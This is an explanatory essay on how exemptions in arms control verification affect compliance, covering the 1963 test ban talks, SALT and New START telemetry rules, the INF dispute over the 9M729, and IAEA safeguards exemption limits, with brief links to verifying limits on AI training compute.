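# Exemptions in Arms Control Verification and Their Effect on Compliance

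## What states disclose under arms control, and what an exemption is

Arms control verification is how states check whether the parties to an arms agreement are keeping it. Every verification process has gaps, many of them deliberate. An exemption is a rule that creates a deliberate gap by keeping certain quantities, places, activities or intelligence methods out of view, as governments have agreed in advance. How much to open to verification was already the central dispute in the talks that led to the nuclear test ban of 1963.

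The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva since the late 1950s. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, so verifying a ban would require on-site inspections. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the American figure was 20, then withdrew the idea in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, down from an earlier demand for 12 to 20.

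By April 1963 Moscow was proposing three inspections and Washington seven. In a joint letter printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". They also described a second deadlock. The Soviet side wanted to fix the number before discussing the inspectors' procedures, while the Western side would not settle the number until it knew what an inspector could do.

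Neither question was resolved. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that when the final round opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev refused all inspections, including the two or three he had previously accepted. The negotiators fell back on one of two drafts that, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Western powers had tabled in August 1962. The first was a full ban with inspections, and the second was a ban without inspections that left out underground tests. The second became the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and anywhere else if the explosion causes radioactive debris to be present outside the state's own territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need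 for on-site inspections. It also allowed the testing programmes to continue underground. In August 1963, the month in which the three governments signed the treaty, American agencies began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests.

### Where the information comes from

A state that wants to check on a treaty partner has four sources of information. The partner's declarations formally state what it holds and where. Its notifications announce particular events, such as movements, tests, exercises and transfers. National technical means are the checking state's own satellites, radars and electronic surveillance. Inspections place the checking state's people or sensors on the partner's territory.

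New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit long-range nuclear forces, used all four. *Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) reports that the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the treaty's early years, and that each had the right to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a Russian missile at random and confirm how many warheads it carried.

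The four sources differ in how far they depend on consent. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, points out that the two powers would run their satellites and listening posts with or without a treaty, since these supply basic intelligence. These systems, known as national technical means, work from outside the other country, and their owner does not have to reveal what they can detect. Inspections take place only if a treaty allows them, often under limits that let the host cover unrelated secrets (managed access). A well-written treaty also gives national technical means some help, and Woolf lists bans on interfering with the collection of information and requirements that the forces limited by the treaty stay in specified areas, where an analyst knows to look for them.

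A government uses these sources in three steps. Monitoring is collecting the data. Verification is sorting the data, testing one source against another and comparing the result with what the treaty allows. Political leaders then judge compliance. Definitions vary. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* counts the political judgement as part of verification, and Woolf divides the whole process into five parts, from the treaty's language to the resolution of disputes. Keeping the judgement separate makes it easier to see that an exemption reduces the information collected in the first step and so leaves leaders with more doubt when they judge compliance in the third.

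Under the American treaties with Moscow, each side judges for itself whether the other is complying. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that these treaties set up commissions where the parties could discuss complaints, but no independent body to collect data or rule on disputes. American officials came to judge verification by whether they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Judgements about compliance seldom depend on the evidence alone. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie et al., 2019) lists other factors, including the gravity of the alleged breach, the credibility of the accuser, the investigative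 tools available and the political climate.

### What counts as an exemption

An exemption is a rule that frees an item, activity, place or monitoring method from a disclosure or inspection duty that would otherwise apply. The other parties have accepted the rule, so a state that uses it does not violate the agreement. For instance, standard nuclear safeguards agreements let a state arrange with the IAEA to withdraw nuclear material from inspection while the material fuels a naval reactor. This is a carve-out, meaning an exemption written for a named purpose, user or place.

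Several other things can leave a treaty partner equally in the dark, and governments often argue about which of them they are facing.

A threshold is a quantity below which a duty does not apply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a plant that makes certain common industrial chemicals must be declared only if its yearly output exceeds a set tonnage. Anything below the threshold is automatically exempt, so nobody has to claim a purpose or ask permission.

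A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty that it accepts less than the full text. France and Britain joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, on the condition that the ban would stop binding them towards an enemy that broke it first. Unlike an exemption, which is part of the text common to all parties, a reservation changes a particular state's obligations.

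No rule permits a refusal of access. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors at Saddam Hussein's presidential palaces, although the Security Council's original demands did not exempt palaces.

An ambiguity is a gap in the wording, and a violation is conduct that the wording forbids. The dispute over one Soviet radar involved both. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required each party to place large early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that was neither on the periphery nor facing outward. Podvig and Woolf recount that the Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and also suggested a reading of "periphery" that would include Krasnoyarsk.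 The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation, but for some years it had defended the radar by citing a permitted purpose and an imprecise term. Exemptions always carry this risk, because the state that claims one is usually the only party that knows whether the claim is true.

By this definition, the underground tests left out of the 1963 test ban are a borderline case. The negotiators had the same motive as for an exemption, but they went further and excluded these tests from the ban itself, so there was no duty to exempt them from.

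Exemptions also differ in what they cover, and the test ban talks produced proposals for some of the types:

- A monitoring method. A state may use what its satellites and intercept stations collect without showing the other parties the data or explaining how it got them.
- An amount. Small quantities of nuclear material or of a toxic chemical may escape accounting that applies to larger ones.
- A purpose. The Western draft for the 1963 treaty allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, even in the three prohibited environments, if the signatories agreed to them. The United States gave up that clause on 17 July in exchange for Soviet acceptance of a right to withdraw.
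- An activity or platform. A military exercise may be too small to require announcement, and a ship, aircraft or satellite may move without any duty on its owner to tell anyone.
- A place. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspectors to earthquake zones, which would have closed the rest of the Soviet Union to them. Kennedy objected that an unexplained tremor in a region without earthquakes would be the most suspicious kind.

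The types of exemption overlap. Naval reactor fuel is exempt because of its purpose, but it is also in a closed place, a submarine, whose movements the navy does not announce.

### Why states ask for them

Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections gave the Soviet Union such difficulty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general answer in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They argue that the access that proves compliance also exposes a state's weaknesses, and that a state may reasonably fear this exposure more than it values the proof.

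They set the argument out as a bargaining game. State A wants assurance, and state B could arm in secret. In each round B can invest in arms at a cost *k*, with probability *λ* of success, and A detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. A deal creates a surplus *S*, because both sides escape the cost of an arms race or a war. Successful cheating would bring B a gain *G* over what it receives when A punishes it. If *δ* is the weight the players give to the next round, A can deter secret cheating only when

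*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side of the condition is what B stands to lose. The first *λ* is there because successful arming becomes known anyway. The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating. The condition sets a minimum chance of detection, which rises with the prize. With invented values of 0.9 for *δ*, 0.1 for *λ*, 1 for *S* and 0.1 for *k*, A needs about a 21 per cent chance of detection per round if *G* is 4, and about 65 per cent if *G* is 8.

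Openness also has a ceiling, because inspectors who look for forbidden missiles may learn where a base is vulnerable or what else a factory makes. Above some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. B foresees this and refuses to open that far. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the floor is below the ceiling. An exemption can therefore save a deal by letting B close the places where its secrets lie next to the weapons the deal limits. A loses some ability to detect violations, but the deal holds as long as the remaining openness is above the floor.

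In the first round of negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to see that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors near stealth technology and radar. From 1986 the Americans asked instead for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan, but judged that it would still provide enough transparency.

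In Iraq, the office charged with concealing Saddam's weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The United States took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. The recordings are good evidence of motive, better than most of what historians have for the Soviet side. They cannot settle Coe and Vaynman's further, counterfactual claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between disclosure and security.

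The severity of the conflict depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also a political scientist, separate two properties that the phrase "dual use" combines. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. The essay in War on the Rocks discusses their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and recognisable from orbit. A fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological agent, and the building around it is full of commercially valuable secrets. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, inspectors need to see more than the host is willing to show, and an exemption broad enough to satisfy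 the host is likely to cover what the inspectors are looking for.

Besides fear of exposure, states have and cite other reasons for limiting verification, including cost. Woolf reports that when the United States and Russia replaced the 1991 START treaty, both wanted fewer notifications and inspections, to reduce expense and disruption to military operations. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of verification as negligible compared with the cost of arming. That seems right for the decision to have a treaty at all, but once a treaty exists, cost can still explain many of the smaller reductions in verification.

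Commercial secrecy is another reason to limit access. During the Cold War, the former CIA director William Colby was asked how Americans would react to communist inspectors in their defence plants. He doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels in its secret workshops, according to *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Disputes over commercial confidentiality also helped to defeat the attempt to give the Biological Weapons Convention an inspection system. The logic resembles Coe and Vaynman's, except that access could harm a firm rather than the state, and the firm may lobby against inspections that its government could safely allow.

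The third rival is domestic politics, and scholars disagree about its role. A Cold War analysis from the Belfer Center at Harvard held that political obstacles at home regularly defeated otherwise achievable agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy them. The SIPRI chapter contains evidence that this reply does not explain. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. A better inspection scheme would not have helped, because the demand was meant to prevent a deal. Domestic politics also contributed to the missile treaty of the 1980s. The Soviet leadership changed its mind about inspections partly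 because it concluded that its generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military strength. Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise judges that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political. A request for an exemption should therefore be tested before it is granted, by proposing an inspection that protects the stated secret. If the state still refuses, the secret was probably not the reason.

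Panda and McKeon were writing for people who want to verify limits on artificial intelligence, where most proposals start from computing. Developers create an advanced AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A cluster's size is often measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Computing appeals to verifiers because it is physical. Chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and the data centres that house them are visible, draw a great deal of power and could keep logs of their use. The War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical US–Chinese agreement under which each side must declare any training run above a set amount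 of computation. It also points out that a cluster that trains a declared model may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces as well, so a monitor who measures the training may learn about the other work.

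## Intelligence collection that treaties do not require states to reveal

The exemption for national technical means protects the state that does the checking, whereas most exemptions protect the state under inspection. The checking state may keep its satellites, listening posts and methods of analysis secret even while a treaty shields them from interference. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote this arrangement into two agreements that they signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, neither of which included a right to inspect. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), also a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), limited the number of launchers for those missiles for five years.

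### The bargain of 1972

Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement set out the same bargain in nearly identical words. Under the first clause, each side uses the national technical means "at its disposal" to check compliance, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. That condition allowed satellites but ruled out spy-plane flights over the other side's territory. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 over its territory in 1960, and at first it considered satellite photography the same offence. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, Moscow dropped the objection in 1963 and never explained why.

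The second clause forbids each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, so long as they operate lawfully. Jamming a receiver or blinding a camera would breach it. The limits of this protection are unclear, because states kept the right to frustrate spying on matters that a treaty does not cover, and the same photograph can serve both treaty monitoring and other spying. A Soviet article on space law argued in 1979 that satellite observation became unlawful once it went beyond monitoring a treaty.

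The third clause bans deliberate concealment that impedes verification by these means, but it does not require a state to help the other side's analysts. Under an exemption in the fourth clause, the ban does not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so shipyards and missile plants could continue any work they already did under a roof in 1972.

This exemption mattered because of submarines. The Interim Agreement capped the Soviet Union at 62 modern missile submarines and the United States at 44, and the baseline included boats still under construction, which satellites could not count while they were inside construction halls. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed the importance of Article V for submarines that were fitting out or in their berths, but this was a unilateral statement and did not bind the Soviet Union.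 The exemption delayed detection more than it prevented it, because a submarine must leave the hall before it can be used. The follow-on treaty, *SALT II* (1979), therefore counted launchers on a converted submarine from when the boat first went to sea, and a converted bomber from when it left the workshop. It also banned shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification.

None of these agreements defines national technical means, although the negotiators defined far smaller matters in detail. SIPRI gives reasons for the omission on both sides. American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems with the Soviet Union, and they feared that a partial list would leave unlisted systems unprotected. American participants in the talks said that Moscow would not recognise US listening stations in third countries, and that Washington would not accept a definition that excluded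 them. Leaving the term undefined let both governments adopt new sensors without renegotiating. It also left the protection of the third-country stations in doubt, because the Soviet Union never accepted that the non-interference rule covered them.

Secrecy also had a diplomatic use. The Kennedy administration stopped officials from discussing satellite photography in 1961, and the silence lasted until President Carter acknowledged the practice in 1978. SIPRI's account suggests that the silence probably helped those in Moscow who wanted to tolerate satellites, since nobody was publicly embarrassing the Soviet Union with pictures of its bases.

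### The Open Skies alternative

The Treaty on Open Skies, which NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed in 1992, took the opposite approach. It gave members the right to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and made almost everything about the flights known in advance. Other members could examine each aircraft and its sensors before certifying them. The treaty allowed only kinds of sensor that every member could buy, and it capped the resolution of optical cameras at 30 centimetres. The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, the host's officials flew on board, and any member could obtain copies of the images.

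Three days' notice of an Open Skies flight gives the host enough time to drive a mobile launcher into a shed, though not to hide a silo or an airfield. In return for accepting this weakness, members got evidence they could all use. A government could show an Open Skies photograph without revealing a secret, because everyone already knew what the camera could do. A satellite image may be sharper and the host may be less prepared for it, but before showing it, its owner has to weigh the benefit against what the image reveals about the satellite. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

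### Missile telemetry from SALT II to New START

Telemetry is the stream of measurements, such as acceleration, temperature and the moment when each stage separates, that a missile sends by radio during a test flight. Foreign antennas can also pick it up. It helps analysts estimate the missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can carry, which SALT II limited. It also helps them estimate accuracy, which SALT II did not limit but which is useful to military planners. A tester can easily withhold telemetry by encrypting the signal, using a weak and narrowly aimed transmitter, or recording the data on a tape inside the missile and recovering the tape.

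SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty. The Soviet Union had started encrypting in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could intercept. The CIA, which had spent heavily on those satellites, wanted a complete ban. Others in Washington thought the United States might want to encrypt telemetry from some of its own tests, and the American delegation never proposed a ban. In 1979 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, said that information essential to verification would not be encrypted. American newspapers later reported tests of a new Soviet missile with all of the telemetry encrypted, and in January 1984 President Reagan included encryption in a list of alleged Soviet violations.

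When American delegates complained about Soviet encryption of telemetry in the two governments' joint commission, Soviet delegates reportedly asked which data the United States needed and which of them it believed were missing. The Americans were reluctant to answer fully because doing so would have revealed how they collected and analysed telemetry, and where their coverage was poor. A rule that bans encryption only when it "impedes" verification is hard to enforce if the complaining side will not say what it needs to see. Enforcement was also difficult because the United States never ratified SALT II, and the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for a commission that came out of the SALT process.

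START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, generally required each side to disclose telemetry from its missile flight tests. According to the official American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the testing side had to hand over tapes of all the telemetry the missile had broadcast within 50 days of each test. It also had to supply a description of the data format and an acceleration profile for every stage. It did not have to take any particular measurement on board, but if it took none, it still had to supply a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

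The remaining exemptions were narrow:

- A re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, could store data on board while hot charged gas around it blocked radio signals. The tester owed the tape only if it recovered it. The American Minuteman II could store such data throughout its flight, because redesigning an old missile would have been expensive.
- A side could encrypt data from former and retired missile types, and from no more than two tests a year of one existing type. Even then it could encrypt only data about the front section, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile.
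- The tester did not have to explain the format of data that a re-entry vehicle itself broadcast.

START I still banned encrypting data on how the stages worked or how the missile released its warheads. The exemptions therefore hid a good deal about the warhead end of the missile but very little about throw-weight or the number of warheads released, which the treaty limited. START I also removed the difficulty that had stalled the SALT II complaints, because a side that received a defective tape could point to the gap on it without mentioning its own antennas. It had 45 days to object. An annex, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred each party from publishing the other's data unless they agreed otherwise.

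New START reversed much of this. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a State Department fact sheet from the day of the signing, explains that the new treaty did not restrict new missile types or throw-weight, so checking compliance no longer required telemetry. The parties would still exchange telemetry for openness, on an equal number of launches up to five a year.

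The treaty's telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, let the testing state make most of the decisions about what to disclose. Before a launch whose data it might later share, a state announced the telemetry frequencies and left the signal unencrypted. On any other launch, it could deny access to the data by any method. Early each year, the parties agreed on how many of the previous year's launches to share, and each chose which of its own to disclose. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* set the number at one launch per side in every year from 2012 to 2019. The exchange excluded data from re-entry vehicles.

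The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected in 2012 that sharing telemetry from only one launch destroyed whatever value the exchange had. The objection has some merit where intelligence is concerned, since a state that chooses which launch to share will not choose the test it most wants to hide. It is less relevant to compliance, because nothing telemetry would show about a Russian missile could violate a New START limit.

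### What has applied since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the duty to exchange telemetry. Wilson notes in *A New Era* that the treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means ended too. A week later, TASS (2026) quoted Russia's foreign ministry as saying that the parties are "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty. Both countries can still observe each other by satellite, but each can now encrypt the telemetry from every missile test.

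One older pledge not to interfere with verification may still be in force. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, has its own non-interference clause, and the arms control analyst Michael Krepon pointed out that the treaty renews every five years unless a party gives notice. The clause protects the means of checking nuclear tests. It might also cover a satellite that photographs both a test site and a missile field, but Russia could revive the old Soviet argument that the clause does not protect collection for any other purpose.

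The larger danger is that a government will mistake the failure of a warning satellite for the start of an attack. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the non-interference rule gave each government some confidence that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. Without the rule, analysts have more reason to suspect an attack when a satellite fails.

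Nothing has replaced the rule. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast from the week the treaty expired, the hosts discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months were up, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were not discussing the subject. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state media article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), but this shared aim does not bar interference with satellites.

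### Does secrecy deter or weaken proof?

Governments justify keeping their collection methods secret by arguing that a cheater who does not know what the other side can see has to hide everything. The Soviet turn to encryption supports part of this argument, since it shows that disclosure can ruin a collection method.

It is less certain that secrecy also deters cheating, because deterrence depends on how likely a state thinks it is to be caught. In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, with the invented values used earlier and a prize of 4, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 21 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent but a state unaware of the other side's best sensors puts it at 10, it will cheat, and the secret capability may catch a violation that a known one would have prevented. If the true chance is 10 per cent but the state believes it is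 40, secrecy preserves the deal. A government cannot easily tell which of these situations it is in. It can reduce the risk by letting others know roughly how good its collection is while hiding the details, and the two powers did something like this with photographic satellites.

The argument against secrecy is that a state that detects a violation may need to show others its evidence. No judge rules on compliance with the American treaties with Moscow, but an accuser still needs to persuade allies and its own legislature, and it has to get the accused state to discuss the facts if it wants the violation to stop. Edward Ifft, writing for the Arms Control Association, argues that intelligence services will never share everything they have with other states, for fear of exposing sources and methods. Exceptions are rare, but Adlai Stevenson showed the United Nations reconnaissance pictures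 of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

### The dispute over the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not ban sea- and air-launched missiles of the same range, and it let the parties test those from a fixed launcher on land. This exemption is central to the American case against the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile.

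The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) reproduces the State Department's account, which says that Russia began developing the 9M729 missile covertly, probably by the mid-2000s. At the Kapustin Yar range, Russia fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which would have been lawful for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, the kind it would use in war, and kept those flights below 500 kilometres. Although each set of tests could look legitimate alone, together they showed that the weapon was banned. By the end of 2018, Russia had fielded several battalions of it.

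Russia denied ever testing a ground-launched cruise missile to a prohibited range. Podvig and Woolf report that it apparently insisted the missile fired over long distances from the fixed launcher was not the 9M729. Russia complained that the United States had offered no evidence. It also made its own accusations about American target missiles, armed drones, and missile-defence launchers in Europe that it said could fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected all of these accusations.

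The accounts differ on a narrow point, whether the two series of tests used the same missile. Podvig and Woolf judge that, by all indications, the United States had convincing evidence that they did. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies, who backed its conclusion, but never with Russia or the public. American officials first raised their concerns in 2013 and openly accused Russia in 2014, but they did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or explain the alleged violation until November 2018. The State Department counts more than 30 senior-level engagements and six expert meetings, and says it gave Russia detailed information. Podvig and Woolf think Russia almost certainly knew which missile was meant, but find that releasing details piecemeal made the dispute harder to resolve.

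If the American account is right, secrecy about intelligence collection helped catch the violation but did not prevent it. Russia must have expected surveillance of a well-known test range, and it arranged the tests to look lawful. It seems to have underestimated how well American analysts could connect them. If the Russian account is right, Russia was innocent and had no way to answer the charge. Outsiders without access to the evidence have to weigh the allies' endorsement of the American account against their possible bias as allies.

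Disclosure may not have saved the INF Treaty. In the comparable case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, the evidence was a huge building that anyone could photograph. Three members of the US Congress visited it in 1987, and both governments agreed on what stood there, though they disputed whether it broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union did not agree to dismantle it until 1989, six years after the first American complaint, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted START. The State Department says that Russian ministers had been looking for a way out of the INF Treaty since 2004, and a government with that aim could have met better evidence with another denial. Publication would have mattered more to third countries, which had to decide whom to blame when the United States withdrew in August 2019.

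Ifft suggests that a state can use secret intelligence without exposing it by directing international inspectors to a suspicious place and letting them find their own evidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, allows a member to base a request for an inspection on information from its national means. A tip is less persuasive than an open explanation, and it may lead nowhere. American tips to United Nations inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war, for example, failed to incriminate the government. Inspectors also need the right to visit the site. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, including the team stationed outside a Russian missile plant, lost that right in May 2001. For the treaty's last 18 years, the only treaty-based way to check a suspicion was the intelligence that neither side had to reveal. A government that learned of a hidden data centre from a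 secret source would need a similar right of inspection to follow up this way.

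## Exempt amounts and purposes in nuclear safeguards and chemical disarmament

Nuclear safeguards work much like an audit, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot find a kilogram of plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must account for the uranium, plutonium and thorium in their peaceful nuclear activities, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency bases its agreement with each state on a standard text of 1972 known as INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. The text's stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons. It also lets states take some amounts and uses of this material out of the accounts.

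### How much a state may exempt

Paragraph 37 allows each state to exempt one kilogram of special fissionable material, which here means plutonium and enriched uranium. Separate allowances cover 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of the most depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. These limits apply to the total exempt material in a country at any one time, so a state cannot claim them separately for each laboratory.

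A kilogram of plutonium counts as a kilogram. Uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. If *w* is the weight and *e* the enrichment, the counted amount is

*we* when *e* is 20 per cent or more, and 5*we*² when *e* is lower.

At 20 per cent enrichment, both formulas give a fifth of the uranium's weight. Below that level, the counted weight drops quickly. At 10 per cent, 20 kg of uranium counts as 20 × 5 × 0.1² = 1 kg, which uses up the allowance. At 5 per cent, a state can exempt 80 kg. The largest exempt stock at enrichment *e* contains 1/(5*e*) kilograms of uranium-235, so the permitted amount of the isotope rises as enrichment falls. This makes sense because weakly enriched uranium needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

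The natural standard for judging exempt amounts is the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of a nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive.

| Material | Most a state may exempt | Significant quantity | Exempt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 12.5% |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.1 kg (1 kg of uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 4% |
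| Uranium enriched to 10% | 20 kg (2 kg of uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 2.7% |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 80 kg (4 kg of uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 5.3% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 100% |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |

The exempt amounts of plutonium and enriched uranium, which share a single allowance, are well below what a bomb requires, but the exempt amount of natural uranium is enough for one. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, assumed that Iraq's centrifuges would leave 0.5 per cent uranium-235 in their waste and that an Iraqi bomb would need 15 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent. On those assumptions, the exempt 10 tonnes of natural uranium would yield about 23 kg. The state would still need an enrichment plant, which it would have to declare. Iraq's stated goal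 was a plant of 1,000 centrifuges making 10 kg a year, which would take more than two years to process the exempt stock. The allowance is therefore safe only as long as inspectors can find secret enrichment plants by other means. A rule exempting small AI clusters would need the same kind of check on how much exempt capacity would be enough for a prohibited training run.

The IAEA has little discretion over these exemptions. Under paragraph 37, material within the limits "shall be exempted" when the state asks, and the state need not give a reason. The agency's board may raise the limits for all states, but the paragraph does not provide for lowering them. The main protection is paragraph 38, which provides for reapplying safeguards if a state processes or stores exempt material together with safeguarded material.

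The exempt amounts are older than the NPT system. The agency's rules of the 1960s, also in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, contain the same four limits. They also exempted plutonium from any reactor that made no more than 100 grams a year, and material produced in reactors below three megawatts of heat, up to six megawatts per country. INFCIRC/153 kept the weight limits and dropped the exemptions for small reactors. A reactor making 100 grams a year would need 80 years to produce a significant quantity of plutonium, but several such reactors together, or one run at higher power than its owner admitted, would need far less time.

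Paragraph 36 exempts material because of how a state uses it, again on request. It covers:

- gram quantities in the sensing parts of instruments;
- plutonium containing more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off so much heat that engineers use it to power spacecraft and would struggle to use it in a weapon;
- material in non-nuclear products, such as alloys and ceramics, from which someone could still recover it.

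Safeguards can end altogether if the material cannot practicably be recovered. The United States follows the same list when it asks for exemptions under its own agreement, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*.

Instruments and spacecraft batteries are easy to recognise, but non-nuclear uses of uranium metal are harder to judge because they require the same metalworking skills as a weapons programme. Iraq told inspectors in 1991 that it had turned a tonne of imported uranium into metal for heavy bullets. It had never obtained an exemption for that work, but it was claiming the kind of non-nuclear use that paragraph 36 covers. The inspectors found Iraq's uranium metallurgy advanced enough for a weapons programme.

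### Plutonium from Iraq's exempted fuel

Iraq separated plutonium from exempted fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and declare its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991), on the fourth inspection that followed, notes that Iraq's April declarations left out some material the agency had exempted, including a fuel assembly from the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 research reactor. The assembly had originally held 1,200 grams of uranium enriched to 10 per cent, and the agency had approved its exemption on 11 May 1986. Under the counting rule, it came to 1.2 × 5 × 0.1² = 0.06 kg, or 6 per cent of Iraq's allowance.

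When the first inspection team insisted on seeing the material in May 1991, Iraqi chemists had already dissolved the irradiated fuel and extracted 2.3 grams of plutonium. Albright, who took part in the inspections, gives 2.26 grams, along with 920 grams of recovered uranium, and dates the work to 1988. The work took place in a laboratory that an Italian company had equipped. Iraqi staff had practised there on unirradiated fuel from 1983 to 1987, and the exempted assembly let them try the process on irradiated fuel.

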